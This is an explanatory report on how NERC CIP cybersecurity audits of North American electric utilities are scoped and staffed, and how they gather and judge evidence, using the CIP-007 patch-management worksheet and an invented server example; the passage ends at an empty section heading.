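# How NERC CIP audits of electric utilities gather and judge evidence

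## Who audits the grid's cybersecurity, and against what rules

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory rules for the cyber and physical security of the equipment that runs North America's high-voltage electricity network. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the standards, which bind the companies that own, operate or use the network. Auditors from six regional organisations collect written procedures, equipment lists, logs and interviews to judge whether those companies did what the standards require.

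A company that follows the rules may still fail to stop an intruder. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, leads a few CIP audits itself each year and publishes an anonymised summary. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) reported that most of the security processes its staff examined met the mandatory requirements, but that potential noncompliance and security risks remained. It also recommended practices that no standard requires. The rest of this report examines how well audit evidence can show whether a company would stop an intruder. AI developers now face the same question, because they have to protect the weights of their models (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) from theft.

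### The chain of authority

According to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, utilities followed NERC's standards voluntarily until the standards became enforceable with the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Act added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, allowing FERC to certify one "Electric Reliability Organization" to develop and enforce reliability standards. FERC certified NERC in 2006, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2009.

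Under Section 215, NERC drafts standards and FERC approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to write or change a standard but does not draft the text. NERC enforces the standards under FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce them independently.

NERC delegates most of the monitoring to six Regional Entities: the Midwest Reliability Organization, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, ReliabilityFirst, SERC Reliability Corporation, the Texas Reliability Entity (Texas RE) and WECC in the west. A utility's auditors normally come from its Regional Entity. FERC has also run its own CIP audits every year since fiscal year 2016, with NERC and regional staff taking part.

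The registered entity, a company on NERC's register, is at the bottom of the chain. Companies register by function, such as generator owner or transmission operator, and the function determines which standards apply. Auditors can therefore see only what has been registered. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a consultancy's summary of the latest FERC staff report, lists new generation that was running before its owners had registered it.

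The register may soon include large data centres. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file standards for "computational loads" by the end of the year and to propose criteria for registering them. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the draft rules would cover loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above, and that in mid-October they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. FERC says it is worried that such sites can change their demand almost instantly and upset the grid's voltage, which is a separate concern from the security of their computers.

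Section 215 is US law, so Canadian provinces adopt NERC's standards through their own regulators and on their own dates. For example, CIP-012-2, the current rule on communications between control centres, took effect in the United States on 1 July 2026. The date is 1 October 2026 in Nova Scotia, according to NSUARB's *NERC Mandatory Standards Subject to Enforcement in NS*, and 1 April 2027 in Québec, according to the Régie de l'énergie.

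### The CIP standards

FERC approved the first eight CIP standards in January 2008. Thirteen are in force in late 2026, and a fourteenth is approved but not binding until 2028. The last number in a standard's name is its version, so CIP-007-6 is version 6 of CIP-007. The table paraphrases one duty from each standard and gives the US date when any approved successor takes effect.

| In force, late 2026 | Subject | Example duty | Approved successor |
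|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-002-5.1a | Categorisation of systems | Rate systems as high, medium or low impact | CIP-002-8, July 2028 |
| CIP-003-9 | Security management | At low-impact sites, be able to cut off a vendor's remote access | CIP-003-10, July 2028; CIP-003-11, July 2029 |
| CIP-004-7 | Personnel and training | Check a person's background before granting access | CIP-004-8, July 2028 |
| CIP-005-7 | Electronic security perimeters | Block all network traffic that has no documented reason | CIP-005-8, July 2028 |
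| CIP-006-6 | Physical security of systems | Escort visitors inside the secured area | CIP-006-7.1, July 2028 |
| CIP-007-6 | System security management | Evaluate new security patches every 35 days | CIP-007-7.1, July 2028 |
| CIP-008-6 | Incident response | Test the response plan every 15 months | CIP-008-7.1, July 2028 |
| CIP-009-6 | Recovery plans | Back up what a system needs for its restoration | CIP-009-7.1, July 2028 |
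| CIP-010-4 | Configuration changes and vulnerability assessments | Authorise changes to a system's recorded configuration | CIP-010-5, July 2028 |
| CIP-011-3 | Information protection | Remove sensitive data from equipment before disposal | CIP-011-4.1, July 2028 |
| CIP-012-2 | Communications between control centres | Protect real-time operating data in transit | None |
| CIP-013-2 | Supply chain | Assess a vendor's security risks before buying | CIP-013-3, July 2028 |
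| CIP-014-3 | Physical security of key substations | Identify substations whose loss could destabilise the grid | CIP-014-4, October 2028 |
| Not yet in force | Monitoring inside the network | Watch internal traffic for anomalies | CIP-015-1, October 2028 |

Two of the versions in force are new this year. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) for April announced CIP-003-9, and its July letter announced CIP-012-2. Because auditors review past years, an audit held now can apply CIP-003-8 to what a utility did through March and CIP-003-9 to what it did afterwards.

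Most of the pending versions come from a single reform. The older standards assume that each function runs on its own physical device, but virtualisation lets one machine run software versions of many computers, which operators can copy, move or delete at will. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), also known as Order No. 919, approved 11 revised standards on 19 March 2026 that accommodate virtualisation without requiring it. They become binding on the first day of the first calendar quarter that falls at least 24 months after the order's effective date. ReliabilityFirst's August letter gives the binding date as 1 July 2028.

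A utility may switch sooner, on dates six, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, if it notifies its Regional Entity. The earliest date is about the end of 2026, so for a year or more auditors may be judging neighbouring utilities against different versions of the standards. One of the 11 standards, CIP-002-7, will probably never apply to any utility. FERC approved its replacement, CIP-002-8, on the same day, and ReliabilityFirst's list of future standards includes only the replacement.

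### How a requirement is built

Each standard contains numbered requirements, many of which have numbered parts. Requirement R2 of CIP-007-6, on security patches, is typical. It requires a utility to document its processes and follow them, so a utility can breach it by failing to do either. A table then lists the systems each part applies to, the duty, and the measures.

Part 2.1 requires a process for tracking, evaluating and installing patches, and a named source of patches for each updatable device. Under Part 2.2, the utility must evaluate newly released patches at least once every 35 calendar days. Part 2.3 allows another 35 days after the evaluation to install an applicable patch, write a dated plan for reducing the risk, or revise an existing plan. Part 2.4 requires the utility to follow the timetable in its plan. A utility can therefore comply while a known vulnerability stays unpatched,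 provided it has a plan to reduce the risk and follows it.

Measures are examples of acceptable evidence. For Part 2.2, the example is essentially a record showing that someone evaluated the patches from the documented sources at least every 35 days. A utility may use other evidence, but it must prove that the evaluations took place. In *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis warns utilities that rely on vendors for compliance that failing to demonstrate it will often lead to a finding of noncompliance. A utility therefore risks such a finding if its engineer reviews every patch on time but keeps no record.

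Time limits increase the amount of evidence. A 35-day limit produces about 31 evaluations over three years for each source of patches, and the utility could have been late for any of them. FERC also approves two gradings for violations. Each requirement has a violation risk factor, which rates the harm that violating it could do, and violation severity levels, which describe how far short a utility has fallen.

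Some equipment cannot do what a requirement demands. Utilities gave FERC the examples of satellite clocks and control panels for electronic doors. Nine requirements in the current standards allow for this with the phrase "where technically feasible". The utility applies for an exception, justifies it, proposes other protection, and explains how it will eventually stop needing the exception. The revised standards replace this phrase with "per system capability" and add the new phrase to six more requirements. Under NERC's proposal, a utility would decide for itself whether a system was incapable, document the limitation, and defend the decision if an auditor later asked.

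NERC and the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, argued that audits and NERC's other monitoring tools would be enough to police these exceptions. FERC found that those tools alone would not necessarily show promptly how many exceptions utilities were taking, from which requirements, or what they were doing instead. It accepted the end of prior approval but directed NERC to publish criteria, make utilities report each exception, and send FERC an annual analysis. FERC was in effect recognising that audits, which cover one company at a time and only at intervals, can miss a practice that spreads across the industry between them.

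### Why some devices get close attention and others little

The requirements for a device depend on how much damage its failure or misuse could do. NERC defines a Cyber Asset as any programmable electronic device, including its software and data. It becomes a BES Cyber Asset if its loss or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment on which the reliable operation of the bulk electric system (BES) depends. The BES is, broadly, everything that operates at 100 kV or more. Having a backup does not exempt a device, so a control server with an identical spare qualifies just as it would without one.

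Utilities group these devices into BES Cyber Systems and rate each system high, medium or low using criteria in CIP-002. Only systems at the most important control centres are rated high. Medium-rated systems include those at very large power plants and at 500 kV substations, and the rest are rated low.

The utility assigns the ratings itself, and a mistake at that step affects everything after it. One criterion gives a medium rating to a control centre that operates at least 1,500 MW of generation within a single interconnection (one of the large synchronised grids). In the 2025 audits, FERC staff found that some utilities had left small sources on local distribution lines out of the sum. Staff had seen cases where one operator controlled more than 500 such sources, with a combined capacity above 1,700 MVA (roughly equivalent to MW here). A utility that leaves them out may rate its control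 centre low and skip the controls that a medium rating requires. Ampyx Cyber's summary of the 2026 audits again mentions shared control centres with low ratings.

High- and medium-impact systems are subject to most of the standards in the table, including the patching requirements. Low-impact systems fall mainly under a short set of controls in CIP-003, and CIP-002 requires a utility to identify the sites that contain them but not to list the systems individually. Auditors' evidence requests also differ by rating. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) describes a detailed inventory of individual devices rated high or medium, with a separate sheet for low-impact devices. Auditors can pick a medium-impact server from the inventory and ask for its patch evaluations on particular dates, but they have no equivalent request for a low-impact controller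 because no patching requirement applies to it.

FERC has been narrowing the gap. When vendors connect remotely to low-impact sites, CIP-003-9 requires utilities to know when a session is active, be able to end it, and detect malicious communications. In March 2026 FERC approved further controls for low-impact systems in CIP-003-11, citing the risk of disruption from coordinated cyberattacks on many of them at once (FERC, 2026). Those controls do not bind utilities until July 2029.

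### Audits and the other monitoring tools

A compliance audit is one of several tools with which a Regional Entity monitors the companies on the register.

- In a compliance audit, the Regional Entity's staff examine a company's evidence against a chosen set of requirements, covering a past period.
- A spot check is a narrower request for evidence, which may follow an event on the grid or test something that the company has already reported.
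- For a self-certification, the company assesses its own compliance with named requirements and submits evidence for its conclusion.
- In a self-report, the company discloses a breach that it has found itself.

Regional Entities may also open investigations, act on complaints and collect routine data on a schedule.

Texas RE says that in most self-certifications it repeats some of the company's work to check the conclusion. For 2025 self-certifications, WECC (2025) planned to notify companies on 15 December and set a due date of 2 March 2026, 11 weeks later. Self-reports depend more on the company's candour. ReliabilityFirst expects a company to report any new violation immediately, and Texas RE "strongly encourages" self-reporting. Texas RE considers each company's record and the risk it poses to the grid when choosing among its tools and deciding the scope of an audit.

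## How an audit is scoped, scheduled and staffed

A Regional Entity estimates how much harm a utility could do to the grid and writes a plan for monitoring that utility. It uses the plan to choose which requirements to check in an audit, and its auditors ask for evidence only on those requirements.

### Assessing the utility's risk

NERC's *ERO Enterprise Guide for Compliance Monitoring* (2016) sets out the common method that the Regional Entities follow. ("ERO Enterprise" means NERC and the Regional Entities together.) The method begins with an inherent risk assessment, which estimates the danger a utility poses because of what it owns, what it does and how its equipment fits into the wider grid.

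Staff start with information the region already holds, such as the results of earlier audits, and ask the utility only for what is missing. They can check facts about its facilities against independent sources such as maps, event reports and reliability studies. They then assess the utility against a list of risk factors, each with preset criteria, and rank the standards that apply to it by how much attention they deserve. They may also add other considerations, using professional judgement.

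NERC's *ERO Enterprise Inherent Risk Assessment Guide* (2014), an earlier version of the method, gives some worked examples. The risk factors for special protection systems, which act automatically to keep the grid stable when something fails, do not apply to a transmission operator that has none. The rules on vegetation near power lines may apply to a utility in the south-western desert, but the region can rank them low because little grows there that could touch a line. The same characteristic can count for less at a small utility than at a large one. NERC told the regions to document their conclusions whenever they excluded a requirement as inapplicable.

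### The compliance oversight plan

The region uses the results of the assessment to write a compliance oversight plan for each utility. The plan covers which requirements the region will monitor, which tools it will use, how often, and how deeply it will test. NERC's *Risk-Based Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program (CMEP)* says the plan is tailored because the risk to reliability differs from one utility to the next.

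Besides past violations, the record that a region considers includes events on the grid, protective equipment that operated wrongly, and data on how often generators and transmission lines were available, according to Texas RE's *Engagement Objectives* (2026), a presentation to utilities. The Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO) updates a plan when a utility's risk changes and assesses the risks of its whole region each year. Texas RE can carry out an unscheduled audit without first updating the risk assessment or the plan.

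A region can also evaluate a utility's internal controls, which are the ways a company prevents or catches its own mistakes. For example, software might alert a manager on day 28 if nobody has evaluated a vendor's latest patches, and a second employee might review the alerts each month. The patching requirement calls for neither, but both make the utility less likely to miss the 35-day limit. Under the 2016 guide, the region can consider such controls when it chooses its monitoring tool, how often to check and how deeply to test. A utility with strong patching controls might therefore complete a self-certification on patching instead of having auditors examine it.

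This saves work on both sides, but the region gives up some direct evidence. If auditors rely on the alert system and skip the patch records, they no longer see whether the evaluations took place. Their confidence then depends on how well somebody tested the alert system and whether it still works as it did during the test.

### The year's priorities

NERC and the regions publish an annual implementation plan that names the risks, called risk elements, that will be priorities for monitoring in the coming year and matches each one to particular requirements. A task force starts writing the plan in the third quarter of the preceding year, according to the Northeast Power Coordinating Council's *2022 Fall Conference Day 1 Slide Deck* (2022). On that schedule, work on the 2027 plan would have begun between July and September 2026.

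The list of risk elements changes slowly. Caraway's *2025 CMEP IP*, written for Texas RE, describes one new element for 2025, on transmission planning and modelling, and seven that stayed the same. According to Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP*, NERC and the regions dropped the element on incident response for 2026 and added one called Grid Transformation. The new element covers the risks from wind, solar and battery plants that connect through power electronics, from very large electricity users, and from shortages of generation. Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP Update* describes a later revision that added an element on the spoken and written instructions that grid operators give one another.

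CIP-008 still requires utilities to keep and test an incident response plan, whatever the annual list of priorities includes. But a region that builds its audits around that list has less reason to look at the plan in 2026 than it had in 2025. The two priorities added in 2026 concern operating the grid more than securing its computers.

The priorities are also only one influence on scope. NERC explained in its *ERO CMEP Implementation Plan* for 2023 that it did not expect every audit to cover every risk element or every requirement matched to one. These elements and requirements are inputs to each utility's oversight plan, and the region can leave them out.

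### What drops out of scope

If a region leaves the patching requirement, CIP-007 R2, out of an audit, the auditors won't request or sample the utility's patch evaluations. The audit could then find no potential noncompliance even if the utility had not evaluated a patch for a year. The report would be accurate about the requirements the auditors examined, but it would not establish that the utility was secure. The region might still learn of the lapse from a self-report or a spot check.

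Leaving a requirement out of an audit can also affect later audits. Regions decide what to examine next partly from compliance history, and a requirement that auditors have never examined usually has no recorded violations unless the utility reported some itself. Its record therefore looks much like that of a requirement the utility has always met. A region can guard against this by recording why it left each requirement out, so that someone can check the reasons when circumstances change.

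When NERC audited Texas RE in 2022, it found that Texas RE had left priority requirements out of utilities' oversight plans without documenting why. Regions may leave priorities out, but without documented reasons a reviewer cannot tell whether an omission was a considered decision or a mistake.

According to its 2026 presentation, Texas RE has added a section to the documents it gives utilities for audits and spot checks. The section explains why Texas RE selected each requirement, how the scope follows from the oversight plan and the annual priorities, and what auditors will look for. This helps a utility prepare, but it doesn't address the gap that NERC found, which concerned requirements outside the scope.

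### Who checks the Regional Entities

NERC audits the regions under Appendix 4A of its Rules of Procedure, the FERC-approved rules for its own work. It once proposed replacing these audits with a different programme. FERC refused in its *Order on Compliance Filings* (2021) and told NERC to submit completed audit reports on all six regions by 30 June 2023. NERC responded with its *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which attached its reports on the regions, including Texas RE.

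NERC can also check a region's conclusions by auditing a utility itself. In May 2022 FERC approved only some of NERC's proposed changes to its monitoring rules and ordered it to restore the original wording elsewhere. According to another NERC filing, one of the affected passages concerned NERC's programme of auditing utilities to verify regional findings. FERC intervened twice in less than 18 months over how NERC checks the regions' work.

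An audit of the region can expose a badly reasoned scope, as it did in Texas. A second audit of the utility can show that the regional team misjudged the evidence, but if it kept the same scope, it would miss the same gaps as the original audit. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program Mid-Year Report* (2025) also covers its monitoring of the regions' audits.

### The timetable

NERC's rules require at least 90 days' notice of a scheduled audit, but utilities may hear about it much earlier. ReliabilityFirst (2025) publishes a timetable that begins 270 days before the opening meeting. The last column of the table below applies it, in calendar days, to a hypothetical audit that opens on 1 March 2027 and has two weeks of meetings and review of the remaining evidence.

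| Step | Timing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityFirst notifies the utility that it has selected it | 270 days before opening | 4 June 2026 |
| Staff begin the oversight plan | 255 days before | 19 June 2026 |
| Audit team reviews the risk assessment and sets the scope | 170 days before | 12 September 2026 |
| Utility receives the formal notice package | 120 days before | 1 November 2026 |
| Utility returns its inventories | 105 days before | 16 November 2026 |
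| Auditors send their sample selections | 90 days before | 1 December 2026 |
| Utility submits all its evidence | 60 days before | 31 December 2026 |
| Deadline for objections to team members | 30 days before | 30 January 2027 |
| Opening presentation, on site or remote | Day zero | 1 March 2027 |
| Final status meeting; evidence review ends | About 7 to 14 days after opening | 15 March 2027 |
| Utility receives the draft report | 55 days after final status | 9 May 2027 |
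| Utility returns its comments | 85 days after final status | 8 June 2027 |
| Exit briefing and final report | 100 days after final status | 23 June 2027 |

The whole process takes about 384 days, of which the meetings and fieldwork take at most two weeks. Auditors do much of their reading before they meet the utility's staff, because all the evidence is due two months before the opening. The evidence includes the completed worksheets, any technical exceptions, and the records the auditors requested in two rounds. A spot check is faster, and its evidence is due about 35 days after the notice.

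The utility has only 15 days after the notice package arrives to deliver its inventories. The auditors then have 15 days to choose their sample, after which the utility has 30 days to find the records. A utility that has not filed evidence as it goes will struggle to reconstruct three years of patch evaluations in that month.

The long notice would defeat the purpose of a surprise inspection, but it does less harm to an audit of past records, because a utility that skipped a patch evaluation in 2025 cannot later perform it on time. The utility can still fix problems that auditors would see in its current state, such as an out-of-date inventory or an untrained employee's access. The evidence is therefore stronger on whether the utility met obligations with deadlines than on how its systems look in an ordinary week.

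The notice package states the terms of the audit. An older MRO template gives the dates, says the scope is based on a risk assessment, and lists the requirements in scope. The stated objective is to review evidence that provides "reasonable assurance of compliance or findings". Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high level of confidence, but not certainty. The template also allows MRO to audit on behalf of other regions, so a company operating in several regions can have one audit. It combines the CIP standards with those on operating and planning the grid.

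At the end of the audit, ReliabilityFirst sends the final report to the utility and to NERC. If the auditors found no potential noncompliance, the utility receives the confidential and public versions together. Otherwise, ReliabilityFirst withholds the public version until enforcement staff have dealt with every finding, so reports with no findings are likely to become public sooner.

### How often audits take place

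The interval depends on what a utility does. NERC's Rules of Procedure have long required an audit at least once every three years for three types of company:

- reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across wide areas
- balancing authorities, which keep generation matched to demand
- transmission operators, which run the high-voltage lines

For other companies, such as those that only own power plants, the region sets the interval through the oversight plan. Low-risk companies can therefore go longer between audits, and the region may rely on self-certifications and spot checks in the meantime. The interval, like the scope, limits the region's evidence, because a region that seldom examines a company collects little evidence of its own about the time between examinations.

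### The audit team

Team members must have no conflicts of interest with the utility and must complete NERC-approved auditor training. The utility learns who they are in advance and can object to them. ReliabilityFirst's timetable sets the deadline for objections at 30 days before the audit opens.

NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Manual* (2020), a common handbook for NERC and regional staff, gives more detailed rules on conduct. It draws on the Generally Accepted Government Auditing Standards, which US government auditors follow, and on the standards of the wider auditing profession. NERC uses these as guidance "to the extent possible" and says its audits do not necessarily have to meet them in full. However, its policy requires staff to follow the parts of the government standards that the manual adopts.

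Those parts cover ethics, independence, professional judgement, competence and quality control. Staff must consider threats to their independence, apply safeguards and document what they did. Auditors also have to keep up their professional education. Judging a firewall's rules or a server's configuration takes more than auditing skill, and the manual separately covers the additional qualifications for CIP work.

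NERC has revised the manual several times since then. ReliabilityFirst announced in May 2026 that version 9 was out, along with version 7 of a checklist that takes auditors through their tasks. The 2020 edition grouped those tasks under planning, fieldwork and reporting. NERC stated in that edition that the manual does not define how to determine compliance with the standards and does not replace professional judgement, training and experience.

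## The audit worksheet: from a requirement to things to verify

For each standard, NERC publishes a Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet (RSAW) that sets out what the auditors need to check and what the utility needs to send. Once the patching requirement is in an audit's scope, the utility fills in its part of the worksheet and returns it with its evidence, and the auditors complete the rest.

The worksheet for CIP-007 shows how this works for security patching, which is requirement R2 of that standard. NERC's *Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* for CIP-007-7 is a September 2023 draft for the revised standard that takes effect in 2028. R2 keeps the same four parts and 35-day limits as in CIP-007-6, the version now in force, although the wording of individual steps varies between worksheets.

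### The fields of the form

The first pages give the utility's name and registration number, the region, the dates, the auditors, and whether the work is an on-site audit, an off-site audit or a spot check. A grid shows which requirements apply to which registered functions. After that, there is space for the auditors' findings and for the utility to name its employees who are expert in each requirement. In an article on preparing for CIP audits, ReliabilityFirst advises utilities to name the people who actually do the work, because the auditors will interview them.

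The form then repeats the same fields for each numbered part of a requirement. Blue marks fixed text, green marks the utility's entries and white marks the auditors' entries.

| Field | Who writes it | Content for patching |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement and measures | NERC | The text of R2 and its parts, copied from the standard |
| Compliance narrative | Utility | How it finds, evaluates and installs patches |
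| Evidence table | Utility | Each file's name, title, version, date, relevant pages and purpose |
| Evidence reviewed | Auditors | The evidence they examined |
| Compliance assessment approach | NERC writes the steps, auditors carry them out | What to verify, such as an evaluation every 35 days |
| Auditor notes | Auditors | Their working notes on the part |

For Part 2.2, a utility might write in its narrative that an analyst collects each vendor's list of patches in the third week of the month, marks the ones that apply, and sends the result to a colleague for review. ReliabilityFirst recommends an informative but concise narrative. The narrative helps auditors understand the records, but it is only the utility's own account, so they still need evidence that the analyst did this every month.

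The evidence table links the narrative to specific files. An entry for one evaluation could name a file dated 21 July 2026, point to pages 3 and 4, and describe the file as the review of operating-system patches. NERC also asks utilities to highlight and bookmark the relevant passages. Otherwise an auditor might have to search a long export covering hundreds of devices for one server.

The auditors list what they reviewed in a separate field, so a later reviewer can compare that list with the utility's and see whether the auditors relied on everything they received. The utility submits the files themselves in response to a separate request spreadsheet, which the next section covers.

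### What R2 requires

R2 covers high- and medium-impact BES Cyber Systems and their associated equipment: firewalls and other systems that control or monitor electronic access, systems that control physical access, and other devices on the same protected network. The table lists each part's duty and time limit, with NERC's examples of evidence.

| Part | Duty | Time limit | Examples of evidence |
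|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Have a process for tracking, evaluating and installing security patches, and identify where patches come from | None | The written process and a list of monitored sources |
| 2.2 | Evaluate whether newly released patches apply | At least every 35 calendar days | An evaluation of the patches from the listed sources |
| 2.3 | Install each applicable patch, or create or revise a dated mitigation plan | Within 35 calendar days of completing the evaluation | An export from a patch-management tool, a check of the software version, or a dated plan |
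| 2.4 | Carry out each mitigation plan | The time set in the plan, unless the CIP Senior Manager or a delegate approves a change | Records of the work |

A mitigation plan describes how and when the utility will deal with the weakness that a patch fixes. The CIP Senior Manager is the executive responsible for the utility's CIP programme.

NERC's *CIP-007-6* explains that an engineer evaluates a patch mainly by determining whether the utility has the affected software or hardware component installed. If it does not, the engineer records the reason and the utility has nothing more to do about that patch. If it does, the 35 days for action under Part 2.3 begin.

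The two 35-day limits can run one after the other. If a vendor releases a patch just after one evaluation, the utility can take almost 35 days to evaluate it and another 35 to install it or write a plan, about 70 days in all. A plan can postpone installation further. The drafters set no maximum for this delay because changing a running control system can threaten reliability, and the work may have to wait for a planned outage. They allow a plan to use an event as its deadline, such as the next scheduled outage of at least two days.

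The utility's list of sources determines which patches it has to evaluate. The sources might include an operating-system vendor, a control-system vendor, or a public vulnerability database. Sometimes a control-system vendor must approve an operating-system patch before a utility can safely install it, and the drafters allow the utility to track that vendor's approvals instead of the original release. In that case, the patch may have been public for some time before the utility's 35-day cycle includes it.

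R2 also does not apply to a weakness for which no patch exists. The drafters wrote that they wanted utilities to manage "all known vulnerabilities", but their notes limit the requirement to patches. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) draws the same distinction and advises utilities to identify every vulnerability that may affect their systems, including those without a patch. A utility could satisfy every step in the R2 worksheet without doing anything about a flaw that attackers are already exploiting but the vendor has not fixed.

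### Documented and implemented

A utility must both write a patching process and follow it, so the worksheet has steps for each duty. The 2023 draft has 13 steps for R2, which the table sorts by what they verify.

| Part | Has the utility documented it? | Did the utility do it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | A written process covers tracking, evaluating and installing patches. The process identifies patch sources. For each system, the utility has identified a source or documented why there is none. | No separate step |
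| 2.2 | A written process requires an evaluation every 35 days. | Staff evaluated the patches from each source at least every 35 days. The results of the evaluations are sound. |
| 2.3 | A written process requires installation or a plan within 35 days. A written process requires plans to include actions and a timeframe. | Staff installed each applicable patch, or created or revised a plan, on time. Each plan includes actions and a timeframe. |
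| 2.4 | A written process requires staff to finish plans on time or obtain approval for a change. | Staff carried out completed plans fully, on time and with any approvals. Active plans are within their timeframes and have any approvals. |

Seven steps concern documentation, and one well-written procedure could satisfy most of them. A utility could pass all seven even if its staff never opened the procedure. The other six concern what staff did. Most of these apply to each source, patch or plan, so the evidence grows with the number of patches. A utility whose engineers install every patch promptly without a written process would pass these six steps but fail the documentation steps.

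Auditors also learn some facts about equipment only from documents. Under Part 2.1, the utility can satisfy the step for a device by documenting that nobody can update its software. The step does not tell auditors to confirm this with the manufacturer, but an auditor who doubts the claim can ask for more evidence.

The same distinction applies where a standard's examples of evidence mention only documents. Part 3.3 of CIP-007 requires a process for updating the signatures that antivirus tools use to recognise malicious code, and the example evidence is documentation of that process. The 2023 draft nevertheless has auditors verify that the utility put the process into practice.

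### One server over three months

In this example, a medium-impact control-centre server runs an operating system from one vendor and grid-control software from another, so the utility tracks two sources of patches. If auditors selected the server in the hypothetical audit that opens on 1 March 2027, a complete R2 submission for July to September 2026 could contain the following records. The dates and patches are invented.

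| Record | Date | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Patch-management procedure, in every version used during the period | In force from July | The documentation steps in all four parts |
| List of the server's two patch sources | Current throughout | Part 2.1 |
| Evaluation of patches from both sources | 18 June | Starting point for the first interval in Part 2.2 |
| Evaluation: patch A applies; patch B does not, because the server lacks the affected component | 21 July | Part 2.2, after 33 days |
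| Proof that staff installed patch A | 12 August | Part 2.3, due by 25 August |
| Evaluation: patch C, for the control software, applies | 24 August | Part 2.2, after 34 days |
| Mitigation plan for patch C: turn off the vulnerable service now, install the patch in November | 16 September | Part 2.3, due by 28 September |
| Proof that staff turned off the service | 17 September | Part 2.4 |
| Evaluation: patch D applies | 25 September | Part 2.2, after 32 days |
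| Proof that staff installed patch D | 20 October | Part 2.3, due by 30 October |
| Proof that staff installed patch C during the outage | 14 November | Part 2.4 |

Showing three months of compliance therefore requires evidence from June to November. The auditors need the date of the June evaluation to tell whether the July one was on time. The October and November records are needed because work on patches C and D was unfinished at the end of September.

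Each evaluation also has to account for the patches that the utility did not install. If the July record listed only patch A, the auditors could not tell whether staff had rejected patch B for a good reason or had missed it. When the record gives a reason, they can check it against a list of the software on the server. One evaluation may cover hundreds of similar servers, but the utility must be able to show what happened to patch A on each.

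### A patch recorded as installed but absent

Suppose the utility's patch-management tool sent patch A to the server on 12 August and recorded a successful installation, but the server reversed the change when it restarted. The records look complete, but the utility has breached Part 2.3 because it had neither applied the patch nor made a plan by 25 August.

The utility would still pass all seven documentation steps. It would also pass the evaluation steps, because staff reviewed the patch on time and correctly decided that it applied. The steps on mitigation plans would not reveal the failure, because the utility thought it had installed the patch and never wrote a plan. Only the step on timely action in Part 2.3 could reveal it, because that step requires auditors to verify, for each applicable patch, that within 35 days the utility either applied it to every device that needed it or made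 a plan.

That step works only if the auditors examine the right evidence. The tool's export would contain the same mistake as the tool, but a check of the software version on the server, or an export of the registry (the settings database on Windows computers), could show that the patch was missing. NERC lists all three as examples of acceptable evidence, so a utility could submit only the tool's export and appear to have met the requirement.

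Auditors can reduce this risk by comparing records from different sources. ReliabilityFirst calls this "stacking evidence" and also suggests that, in complex cases, a utility's expert demonstrate a system live. For this server, the expert could open the list of installed updates in front of the auditors.

A live demonstration shows the server only as it is on that day. If an update in October included the fix from patch A, the server would look properly patched in March 2027, even though it had run without the fix for about two months. A record taken from the server in August would have shown that the fix was missing.

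The utility's regular reviews might not find the missing patch either. Part 2.2 covers patches released since the last evaluation, so staff would have no reason to consider patch A again in August. The utility needs a separate check that compares the server with the installation record. *CIP-007-6 R2 Security Patch Management*, a Texas RE presentation by Rosemond (2026), suggests that utilities ask whether they have controls to verify that a patch was installed. R2 does not expressly require such a control. Rosemond's article for utilities, *Security Patch Management*, recommends tools that log installation confirmations automatically, which would prevent clerical errors. Such a tool would not help with patch A unless it checked the server again after the restart.

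### When the worksheet and the standard differ

The worksheet does not change what a utility must do. On its first page, NERC describes it as a reference document and not a substitute for the standard. Regions must judge compliance by the language of the standard, and FERC's orders prevail over anything in the worksheet that conflicts with them. NERC also warns that evidence matching the worksheet's examples does not necessarily prove compliance, and that auditors may ask for evidence the worksheet does not mention.

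A worksheet can be stricter than its standard. CIP-007-6 requires a mitigation plan to include a timeframe and planned actions to mitigate the vulnerabilities that a patch addresses. NERC's September 2014 draft of the *Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* for CIP-007-6 told auditors to verify that the plan "mitigates each vulnerability", so they would have had to judge whether it worked. The 2023 draft returns to the standard's wording.

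The difference matters to a utility that plans to block one route to a vulnerable service but leave another open. The utility could argue that it has planned actions to mitigate the vulnerability, as the standard requires, even though the plan would not stop every attack. The auditors could reply that an action counts only if it addresses the vulnerability in some real way. The auditors would have to settle the question from the standard, even if a worksheet step demanded complete mitigation.

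The 2023 draft contains another example, in a part of CIP-007-7 about closing unneeded network access. The requirement printed in the worksheet applies "per system capability" and does not mention other protection for systems that cannot comply. One step nevertheless requires auditors to verify that the utility has compensating measures in place for those systems. A utility without them would fail the step, but an auditor would need a basis in the standard or a FERC order before concluding that it had breached the requirement.

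A worksheet can also be looser than the standard, which is more dangerous for a utility that treats it as a checklist. In the 2014 draft, auditors checked for a patch source for each item of software or firmware on a device. In the 2023 draft, they check whether the utility has identified "one or more patching sources" for each system. The server in the example would pass that step if the utility listed the operating-system vendor but forgot the vendor of the control software. Staff could then miss patch C, and the evaluations would still show a perfect record for the one listed source.

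The standard leaves some room for argument because it requires "a source or sources" for the devices it covers. The drafters' notes support the stricter reading, since the drafters expect a utility to identify sources again when it changes or adds software on a device. An auditor could reasonably rely on these notes in asking why the control software had no source. Passing the worksheet's step would not settle the question in the utility's favour.

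NERC writes each worksheet for a particular version of a standard and warns that it may update worksheets less often than standards. Utilities that adopt the revised CIP standards early will need the worksheet for the version they chose and will have to check its steps against the new text.

### CMEP Practice Guides

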